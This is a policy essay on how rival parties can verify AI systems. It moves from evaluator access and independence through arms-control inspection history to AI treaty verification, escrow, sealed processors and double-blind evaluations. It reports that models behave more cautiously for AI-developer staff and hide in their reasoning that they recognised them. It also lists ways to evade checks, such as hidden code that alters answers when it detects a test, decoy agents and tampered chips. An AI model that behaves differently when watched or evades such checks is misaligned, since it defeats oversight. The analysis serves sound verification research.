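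A developer can therefore weaken an evaluation without redacting anything, by limiting what the evaluator sees. Apollo's right to discuss the limits of its work lets outsiders learn that this may have happened. Using that right is risky for Apollo, however, because OpenAI decides how much more it will see. OpenAI's head of research has now publicly accused Apollo of applying pressure, and few evaluators could withstand many such disputes.

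OpenAI could have commercial reasons for caution, because training records from several models would reveal how its methods had changed. But it chose Apollo, set the terms for redaction and had worked with the group before. Chen's published reply disputes Apollo's description of the access and does not mention trade secrets.

### Does access produce evidence?

An evaluator may see all of a company's records and still be unable to tell whether its AI is safe. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points to this problem, which better contracts will not solve.

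Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none. He thinks auditors mainly need to talk to people, and that an audit team needs an expert to match each role in the development team. METR sent the equivalent of two and a half people to Anthropic, so it could examine one question in depth but could not cover the whole company.

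Evaluators also lack agreed methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science is not yet developed enough to support the verification and auditing that people talk about. An accountant can compare a company's books with established rules, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra concludes that the evidence itself should be public, because researchers cannot develop standards while relying on judgements they cannot examine.

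If Cotra is right, redaction does more harm than it would in a mature field. No standard test exists yet, and other researchers would use the redacted details to build one. If there were a standard test, METR could report whether Anthropic had passed, and readers would need few details.

A model may also behave differently for an evaluator. In August, Transluce reported that models changed their behaviour depending on who they believed was talking to them. Their answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer with employees of AI developers. The effects were small on average, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer reveal in their reasoning that they have recognised the person. Even an evaluator with an employee's access could get misleading answers from such a model.

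Chiodo expects evaluators who have a desk at a company and go to staff drinks on Fridays to find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and that an Anthropic employee recently left for METR. METR says that it takes no funding from leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that people from the companies are well suited to the work.

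Even a moderate loss of independence could matter to the carriers. Suppose a neutral evaluator would detect 80% of Alder's plans to keep the vans. If friendship or fear of losing access led the evaluator to report only 60% of the plans it detected, it would report 48% of all such plans. Keeping cooperation stable requires 50%, so Alder would gain slightly by cheating.

Access still matters, because METR needed the private risk report to show how close Anthropic's own figures came to a factor of two. Brookings' title is right that access alone proves nothing, but an evaluator without access has much less to draw evidence from.

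### What laws and agreements require

All the evaluations described so far depend on a company's consent, and so does some government testing. Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said on 3 December, in an answer published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that Britain's AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. But *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for British testing. The two statements are compatible because Elmore did not say the institute tests every model.

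Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. It can appoint independent experts to help, and it can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires officials and experts to protect the trade secrets they see. It does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer could argue that the Commission has no power to inspect a model it uses only internally.

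Illinois has gone furthest in the United States. Its new law will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Three proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but Congress has passed none of them.

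The White House prefers voluntary commitments, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines they have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still show the auditor little until the summer.

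| Law, proposal or agreement | Who would see inside the developer | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|
| British pre-release testing (voluntary) | The AI Security Institute | Only the results that the institute or the developer publishes |
| EU AI Act | Commission officials and experts they appoint | Little from an inspection, but the Act also makes developers publish a summary of their training data |
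| Illinois audit law | An independent auditor, from 2028 | Whatever the auditor or the developer makes public |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Possibly that the government had blocked a model |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | The same kind of regulator, which would have to approve advanced models before release | Roughly when a new model was ready, if applications became public |
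| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the company | Little, unless an evaluator later took a job with a competitor |
| White House accord (voluntary) | An auditor that the company hires | The timetable for safety controls |

These measures target companies that develop powerful models, and most would do little to help Birch. If Alder rents such a model, gives it a prompt and tools, and uses it to negotiate for vans, an audit of the model's developer would not normally cover Alder's instructions. Birch would need a right to inspect those instructions in its contract with Alder, and the two carriers would have to agree on an evaluator and pay for the work themselves.

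## Inspection between hostile states, from nuclear weapons to AI

Alder and Birch could write a right of inspection into their contract, and either could sue if the other refused. Hostile states have no court to enforce such a right, and what an inspector sees could help a rival plan an attack. Yet since 1988 some of them have let rivals' inspectors into their missile bases and factories, and their engineers have built machines that check a weapon without revealing its design.

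### Too little to catch cheating, or enough to help an attack

States seldom agree to stop an arms race, even when both would save money by doing so. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat secretly. A state could remove that fear by allowing inspections, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because inspectors would also see other things, such as how a base is defended.

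In their model, a host state may secretly build a weapon, and a monitoring state may respond by attacking or by arming itself. The host decides whether to admit inspectors. Inspection makes the monitoring state more likely to catch secret arming, but it may also improve that state's chances in a war.

An example with invented numbers shows how this limits a deal. Suppose a secret weapons project costs the host 1, has a 20% chance of success and would be worth 30 if it succeeded. The host expects to gain 0.2 × 30 − 1, or 5, by cheating. The deal saves the two states 10 between them, and the monitor offers the host all of it as a reward for complying. The host loses this reward if inspectors catch the project or if the project succeeds, because the monitor then learns of the new weapon. If inspectors catch a fraction q of unfinished projects, a host that cheats loses 10 × (0.2 + 0.8q) on average.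 This loss equals the expected gain of 5 when q is 0.375, so inspections must catch at least 37.5% of unfinished projects to deter cheating.

The monitor's incentive to attack sets the upper limit on inspection. If inspections that caught more than 30% also revealed enough for a successful attack, the monitor would attack, and no level of inspection would satisfy both sides. If the threshold were 60% instead, any level from 37.5% to 60% would work. In the van swap, Alder could pay Birch for what inspection cost it. States can't always solve the problem with payments, because the monitor's gain from attacking and the host's gain from expelling the inspectors and arming may together exceed the total value of peace to both sides.

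Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspection revealed only whether the host was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and even if the inspection was imperfect. This is a strong argument for working to reduce what inspectors learn by accident, as well as to catch more cheating.

A state can sometimes see enough from outside to check an arms limit without inspection. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and only inspectors could have told which a factory was preparing to make. Britain refused inspection because it would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France would then have doubted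 Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

Iraq shows that the problem can end in war. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the visits it obstructed were to places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office. The inspectors had good reason to go there, because the palaces were large enough to hide a weapons project and the office was responsible for concealing such projects. But the office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

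Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so his intention to cheat gave him another reason to limit inspections. Coe and Vaynman's reading is still persuasive, because captured recordings show his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

### How the Soviet Union came to accept inspectors

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union kept American inspectors out. The two countries could still agree to limit long-range missiles in 1972, because each could count the other's silos by satellite. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count because they were smaller and travelled on trucks that could move at night. In talks that began in 1980, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused because it believed inspectors would use the visits to study the strengths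 and weaknesses of its other weapons.

In October 1986 the Soviet Union agreed in principle to intrusive inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with the United States in December 1987. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research centre that publishes declassified documents. FAS reports that American teams carried out 452 inspections and that the United States escorted 270 foreign teams at its own sites.

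Coe and Vaynman attribute the change partly to Soviet political leaders reassessing the risks. The leaders decided that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing to reveal but would not help the Americans win a war. The Americans, meanwhile, realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same rights in American factories, and dropped their demand that inspectors be allowed to go anywhere.

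A missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, shows how the narrower kind of inspection worked. It had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and also made the similar-looking SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The Americans had to make sure that nobody was hiding an SS-20 inside a slightly larger SS-25 (The Moscow Times, 2012). American inspectors kept a permanent watch at the plant and used an imaging system called CargoScan on missiles as they left (FAS). Coe and Vaynman say the sensor was designed to show whether a missile was the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. The treaty allowed inspections for 13 years, by which time experts expected the missiles to be nearly obsolete, according to ADST's *The INF Treaty Part III Crossing the Finish Line* (2016), an oral history by American diplomats.

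The National Security Archive says the inspections were based on an American "any time and place" proposal of March 1987, and that the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting it. Coe and Vaynman, however, say the final treaty avoided inspections of this kind. Both accounts may be right, since the Americans could have retreated from the proposal after the Soviets accepted it. The treaty gave inspectors access to listed sites.

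The declassified documents also show that Gorbachev wanted the treaty as a step towards much larger cuts in weapons, so a safer inspection method was probably not enough by itself. Vaynman's later book about such political causes argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

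### Chemical plants and drug companies

Treaties on chemical and biological weapons have to deal with private companies, whose secrets are closer to those of an AI developer. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state. The host has no right to refuse, but managed access procedures let it protect secrets during the visit. The host can cover equipment, log off computers, put away papers and ask inspectors to choose rooms at random instead of inspecting them all. If it keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way.

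Suppose inspectors suspect that a pesticide plant has made nerve gas. The company can cover the control panel, which shows temperatures and yields, and let the inspectors take a sample from the tank. Their analyser has a mode that reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so they can find nerve gas without learning the recipe for the pesticide.

Chemical companies helped shape these rules and tested them in trial inspections, and the main American trade association campaigned for the treaty. Inspectors have since made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants. But no member demanded a surprise inspection of a suspected site in the treaty's first 25 years, so managed access was not tested in the hardest cases. The United States also made an exception for itself in 1998, when Congress let the president refuse such an inspection on grounds of national security.

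The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not provide for inspections. Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol to add them, but the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would put biodefence work and companies' confidential information at risk while catching few violators. PhRMA, which represents American drug companies, had opposed routine visits. A company's most valuable secret may be the strain of microbe that makes its drug. A thief needs only a few living cells because they multiply, much as a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights to make more.

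Trade secrets were only part of the reason. The same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a laboratory can sterilise its equipment before inspectors arrive. Inspectors would therefore have needed to see more than they did at a chemical plant, and might still have found nothing.

| Case | What inspectors needed to find out | Secrets in the same place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
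| INF Treaty | Whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type | Designs of permitted missiles | A sensor at the plant, and 13 years of inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Whether a plant had made or stored banned chemicals | Recipes and yields | Managed access and thousands of routine visits |
| Biological weapons protocol | Whether ordinary equipment had made a weapon | Microbe strains, biodefence research | Rejected by the United States in 2001 |
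| Iraq | Whether any building hid weapons work | How Saddam's guards protected him | Obstruction, then war |

Inspection worked best when inspectors needed to establish only a narrow physical fact and had an instrument that could do so without recording much else. Political will also mattered. The chemical industry wanted the chemical weapons treaty, but PhRMA, the US drug industry's trade group, did not want routine visits under the biological weapons treaty.

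### A machine that shows only a red or green light

US–Russian treaties have limited missiles and bombers, partly because states lacked a reliable way to verify that a rival had dismantled a warhead, as *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* notes. An inspector can check whether a container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the measurement itself reveals secrets about the design. An information barrier lets a machine make the measurement and keeps the inspector from seeing it. MacArthur, in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, describes how this works at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. For a single test of mass, the steps would be:

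1. The two states agree on a threshold that is not secret, say 2 kilograms of plutonium.
2. The inspector watches the machine measure some unclassified plutonium with all its screens on, to see that it works.
3. The host switches the screens off and puts the closed container in front of the detector.
4. A computer inside the machine calculates the mass of plutonium and compares it with the threshold.
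5. A green light comes on if the mass is above 2 kilograms, and a red light if it is not.

The light gives the inspector one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The two states have to fix that question in advance. If the inspector could keep changing the threshold, six tests would be enough to find a mass between 0 and 8 kilograms to within an eighth of a kilogram, because each answer halves the range.

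Engineers at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, built a portable version and tested it at a warhead plant in 1999. Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, explains that one processor handled the secret data and another ran the keypad and display. The machine had no permanent memory and could show only "yes", "no" or "failure".

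The host would supply the machine, so the inspector also needs to know that its green light can be trusted. At Sandia, inspectors could scan the metal case in about ten minutes and compare the result with an earlier scan. The comparison revealed holes that someone had drilled and filled. Inspectors could also type in a number, which the machine used to calculate a digital fingerprint of its software. The machine passed if the fingerprint matched one from an identical machine with the correct software. A cheating host might try to hide a clean copy of the software in the machine and calculate the fingerprint from that, so inspectors also need to examine the hardware. Birch would face the same problem with an agent running on Alder's computers.

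Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a threshold also lets a cheat work out how much it can get away with. Seager says the threshold may have to be considerably lower than the true mass. If a warhead held 4 kilograms of plutonium and the threshold was 2, the host could remove almost half the plutonium and still get a green light.

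### Checking a warhead without measuring its secrets

An information barrier has to protect a secret measurement from hackers and spies. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to avoid making that measurement, first in a 2012 conference paper and then in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014).

They explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them, which makes him fairly sure that the last pair matches too. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If Bob counts the same total in both, the bags must have held the same number, but he can't work out how many marbles each bag held.

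For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. The host shines a beam of neutrons through the warhead onto detectors that can form a bubble when a neutron strikes. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with enough bubbles to bring a genuine warhead's total to an agreed number. If that number is 1,000, the host loads 700 bubbles at a spot where a genuine warhead would add 300, and 400 at a spot where it would add 600. When the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees about 1,000 everywhere and learns nothing about the design. If a fake adds 450 bubbles at the first spot, the total is 1,150, a much larger difference than random variation would normally produce.

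A host could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspector randomly decides which set of detectors to use on the item under test and which to use on a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A host that has prepared one set for the fake and one for the reference has an even chance of being caught. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

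*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of this approach, with small cubes of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead. When the test object matched the reference, the counts varied randomly around the agreed total of about 1,200. The test clearly exposed three fakes, in which the researchers had swapped the two sides, added a steel cube or removed one. The result was less clear for a fourth, in which aluminium replaced one steel cube. A genuine object would produce such a result by chance about 1.3% of the time, and the researchers recommended stricter or repeated tests for such small changes.

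Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia found problems that bench tests with cubes don't reveal. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, they note that the test shows only that two objects are alike, so a row of empty containers would pass if the reference were also empty. The inspectors would need a warhead they trusted, perhaps one taken from a deployed missile, and would have to guard it between visits. Errors can also leak secret information about the warhead. If the host forgot to switch on the neutron beam, the inspector would see the counts preloaded into the detectors and could work out the warhead's own counts. Even a slightly misaligned warhead would leave visible edges in the counts.

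No state has used the method in a treaty. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) notes that decades of research have not produced an ideal way to verify warheads.

### Plans for checking an AI agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to a possible treaty on AI. It considers rules for work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, such as requiring developers to test a powerful model before releasing it widely. Inspectors would have to check that each state's declared work followed the rules, that its known data centres did nothing else, and that it had no hidden ones. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification.

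| Layer | What it would check | What the host might expose | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which programs and models the chips ran | Code, data and weights, if the logs leaked | Hide a backdoor in the chip or break its security |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the traffic matched the declared work | Data passing between chips, including parts of a model | Disguise the traffic or tamper with the tap |
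| Power meters and other sensors, plus re-runs of declared work | Whether the declared work accounted for all the chips' activity | The scale and timing of work, and the code and data needed for re-runs | Write code and data that pass a partial re-run |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff knew about | Whatever a whistleblower chose to reveal | Use a few loyal people |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts were consistent | Methods that staff mentioned by accident | Choose and train good liars |
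| National intelligence | Hidden data centres and secret projects | Anything a spy or satellite found | Conceal the work or mislead the spies |

Baker and colleagues say that a full version of each layer could verify compliance by itself. If three independent layers each caught only half of all violations, a violation would have a one-in-eight chance of escaping all of them. But a small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, so those layers may fail at the same time.

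The layers that depend on people need little new technology. Those built around chips, cables and sensors would probably be easy to get around until engineers solve a long list of problems. The paper offers a plausible answer to each problem it identifies, but these answers are much weaker evidence than a working system that experts have tried to break.

Baker and colleagues also mention that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear agreements do, so that a state could not hide cheating just by refusing inspection. The danger, as Iraq shows, is that a state may refuse an inspection to protect a different secret. A treaty could reduce this risk by copying managed access and requiring a state that refuses one kind of check to offer another.

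Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, start with what inspectors could do now. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. Inspectors would learn where the chips are and perhaps how guards protect the building, without needing to see any code. A state could evade these checks by smuggling chips to a secret site, so inspectors would also have to track chips from the factories that make them.

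Future chips could report their location by answering signals from servers in known places. A signal can't travel faster than light, so if the answer comes back within two thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could give a false location.

Inspectors could check that a data centre had not trained a forbidden model by accounting for its chip-hours. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose it declares enough ordinary work to fill 7 million of them, and inspectors confirm this by re-running a random sample. The remaining 200,000 would be far too few for a forbidden training run that needs 5 million, but 25 such centres working together would have enough. Scher and Thiergart consider such distributed training one of the main difficulties, and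 think inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. The re-runs are also hard to arrange, because they require a computer that both states trust with secret code.

One of the more promising ideas is to limit the connections between chips, which inspectors could do without looking at code. They would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, since text contains little data, but they could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates needed to train a big model. An inspector would learn how the chips were connected and little else. A state could get around the limit with a hidden cable or by inventing a training method that sends less data.

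A more ambitious option is a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could compare the chip's memory with the work its owner had declared. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but that most of the mechanisms in their catalogue still needed years of research. They also hoped to verify that one state's tests of another's model were genuine. Sealed hardware would protect both the model and the tests, but they warned that existing chips might not withstand attack by a powerful state.

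### How far the comparison with nuclear weapons goes

Inspectors can count and seal warheads and find them again the next year, but a model's weights are easy to copy. A country that promised to delete a dangerous model could delete one copy and keep another, and no search of its declared data centres would prove that it had kept none.

Chips are a better match for nuclear material. Coe and Vaynman argue that a ban on producing plutonium or enriched uranium is easier to verify than a ban on turning them into bombs, because production needs large plants and takes a long time. Training a leading model also needs large buildings full of specialised equipment, which only a few companies can make. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A treaty could therefore do more to stop a state from secretly training a new model than from using one it already has.

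Chips also have far more civilian uses than warheads. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian value affects arms control. Arms control is harder when inspectors can't easily tell civilian use from military use, and when both happen in the same places. Both conditions apply to AI. The same chips could run a shopping assistant in the morning and plan an army's supplies in the afternoon, and a company may keep its most valuable models in the building that houses them.

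Inspection results also go out of date faster for AI systems than for warheads. Inspectors can seal a warhead's container and check a year later that nobody has opened it, but a developer may change its agent's instructions or software every day. Inspectors would need a way to approve updates quickly, and each approval would give a developer another opportunity to cheat.

The red or green light may be the hardest part to copy. Physicists know what distinguishes weapons-grade plutonium and how to measure it, but evaluators have no comparable threshold for whether an AI system will obey its instructions, so even a perfectly secure test might not show whether it will. Information barriers are better suited to checking facts such as how many chips a data centre has or how much computing power a training run used.

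The zero-knowledge test has a similar limit. It would be easy to show that a rival was running the model an evaluator had approved, but, as with the row of empty containers, this would help only if the evaluator had been right to approve it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two countries most likely to need such a treaty, have discussed AI at the highest level but have announced no inspections. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also began a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super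 intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the meeting.

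An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers. It reveals only what each government chooses to report, so it avoids the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. The superpowers set up their first hotline in 1963, 24 years before they signed a treaty that let inspectors in.

Inspectors would also need a precise rule to check against. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so the Americans at Votkinsk knew what to look for. Trump said he and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen but did not go into how to define it.

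## Escrow, sealed hardware and cryptographic proofs

Because Birch's agent is software, Alder has options that the missile inspectors at Votkinsk lacked. A neutral custodian could hold a copy of the agent, a sealed processor could test it, or Birch could prove facts about it mathematically. These options differ mainly in whom the two carriers would have to trust.

### Leaving a copy with a custodian

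Software companies have used escrow for decades. A hospital that buys a booking system normally gets a program it can run, but not the source code programmers need to repair it, so nobody could fix the system if the supplier went bankrupt. The supplier therefore deposits the source code with an escrow agent, who releases it to the hospital if the supplier closes or stops maintaining the product. The contract usually lets the supplier object to a release, in which case an arbitrator decides.

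The hospital also needs to know that the deposit is usable. The cheapest check confirms that the files open and match the list in the contract. For a higher fee, the agent builds the program from the deposited code and compares it with the version the hospital runs. Suppliers have to renew the deposit after each update, or the hospital may end up with code for an outdated version.

Some escrow companies now offer to hold AI models for customers who depend on a developer that might fail. The custodian would need the model's weights, the code that runs them, and enough specialised chips to check that the deposited model gives the same answers as the one on sale.

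Birch would never agree to release its agent to a competitor, so Alder wants a different service, in which the custodian keeps the agent, runs Alder's tests on it and reports the result. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes software that supports this arrangement, among others. The model's owner and the test's owner each send their material to a third party, which runs the test and publishes the score.

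Escrow could also secure the promise without any inspection. Birch could deposit its weights, which Alder would receive if the vans never arrived. The threat would be effective, but if an arbitrator released the weights by mistake, Birch would lose far more than the vans are worth, so a cash deposit makes more sense.

A custodian that held models from several developers would be one of the industry's most attractive targets for theft, since a single break-in could yield all of them. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet keep out the most capable states, and a custodian would probably do no better. The custodian might also favour one side, because of who pays it or because its government can order it to hand over what it holds.

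In 1993, the US government proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones. Two federal agencies would each have held half of every chip's key and released the halves only to investigators with legal authority. Critics objected that stored keys would attract thieves and that both agencies answered to the same government. The public showed little interest in the devices, and the government abandoned the plan.

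Rival developers could divide custody more evenly. Birch could encrypt its agent and split the key among custodians in three countries, so that any two could rebuild the key but one alone would learn nothing. Two custodians could still collude. If the contract required all three, a single captured custodian could block an inspection by refusing to take part. However many custodians are needed, someone has to assemble the key to run a test, and Birch's agent is then unencrypted on somebody's computer.

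### An inspection inside a sealed processor

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to remove that moment of exposure. Suppose Alder and Birch use one to test Birch's agent. The inspection would go like this:

1. The carriers agree on a test program. It will run Birch's agent through 1,000 staged van swaps that Alder supplies, and report "pass" if the agent keeps its promise in at least 950 of them.
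2. One carrier rents a machine and starts the program in a TEE. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of all the software it loads, including the operating system.
3. Each carrier sends the TEE a fresh random number. The chip signs a statement containing that number, the fingerprint and a new encryption key. It signs with a secret that the manufacturer built into it.
4. Each carrier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the fingerprint with one it has calculated from its own copy of the program. The random number shows that nobody is replaying an old statement.
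5. Birch encrypts its agent with the new key and sends it in. Alder does the same with its staged swaps. Only the TEE can decrypt them.
6. The program runs the test and sends both carriers a signed "pass" or "fail", together with fingerprints of the agent and the swaps.
7. The TEE shuts down and destroys the key to its memory, so nothing readable remains.

Alder can't train a copy on the agent's replies because it never sees them, and since the staged swaps are hidden from Birch, it can't train its agent to pass them. The carriers would have to limit the number of tests, because Alder could piece together a secret from many yes-or-no answers, just as an inspector could work out a warhead's mass.

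A program's fingerprint is useful only if both carriers have read the program. Both therefore need the source code, and every build must produce exactly the same file so that each carrier can calculate the fingerprint independently. This is a problem when the code is also secret. Birch may need its own software to run its agent, but Alder would be foolish to approve code it cannot read.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting owners black out parts of their code as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list might allow the program to add two tables of numbers, but would exclude any operation that can send data out of the machine. Alder would not learn how Birch combines these operations, but would know that the hidden code can't send out Alder's tests. The list does not stop hidden code from changing the agent's answers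 when it recognises a test.

The inspection also covers only the copy that Birch submits, and Birch could send a different agent to the real negotiation. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to deal with this. After the audit, the TEE posts the signed result in a public log. The owner then runs the model for customers inside another TEE, which looks up the result and doesn't start if the model's fingerprint doesn't match. Every reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model and its score.

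If Birch negotiated this way, Alder would notice a decoy at once, because the decoy's replies would lack the right signature. This is the best available answer to the decoy problem that game theorists left unsolved. The fingerprint would have to cover the agent's standing instructions as well as its weights, or Birch could rewrite the instructions after the audit.

### What the prototypes cost

Evaluators of AI models had their own reason to develop these methods, because testing a model through its developer's API exposes the test questions to the developer. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey in which 42% of the research papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way.

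They compared the resources needed for several ways to keep both the model and the test private. The table shows their results for Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters (learned numbers).

| Who does the calculation | Seconds per example | Time for all 5,153 examples at that rate | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted third party | 0.0530 | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
| A TEE using an Nvidia H100 chip | 0.0535 | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
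| The two owners, by cryptography alone | 12.27 | 17.6 hours | 199,000 GB |

The TEE added about 1% to the running time for Llama 2 and 18% for a much smaller language model. With cryptography alone, neither owner hands its secret to anyone. Their computers exchange scrambled numbers in a procedure called secure multi-party computation, which reveals only the result. Both sides still have to know the model's architecture, and the version in the table assumes that both follow the procedure honestly. A rival would need one of the existing versions that don't make this assumption.

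Schnabl and colleagues got much worse figures from a TEE that could use only an ordinary processor. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters produced 1.84 tokens per second in the TEE, compared with 202 on a graphics chip outside a TEE. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor that has no TEE. Most of the extra cost came from the slow processor, which explains why a TEE on a modern AI chip did so much better.

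Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version. They would let a developer audit a compressed model and sell the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. That is reasonable when the developer is honest, but a dishonest rival could look for a model whose two versions behave differently.

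The human steps took much longer than the computing in a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the partners took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on a test and run it, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the computation took only 71 seconds of that. The partners used GPT-2, a small public model, instead of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of public biology data instead of the institute's own. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot had not reached its main goal, because neither side had put a real secret at risk.

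### The test of Gemini

OpenMined reached that goal in 2026 with Google DeepMind. Two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, with unpublished questions. AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded, used questions from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean setting. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see Gemini's weights and Google could not see the questions.

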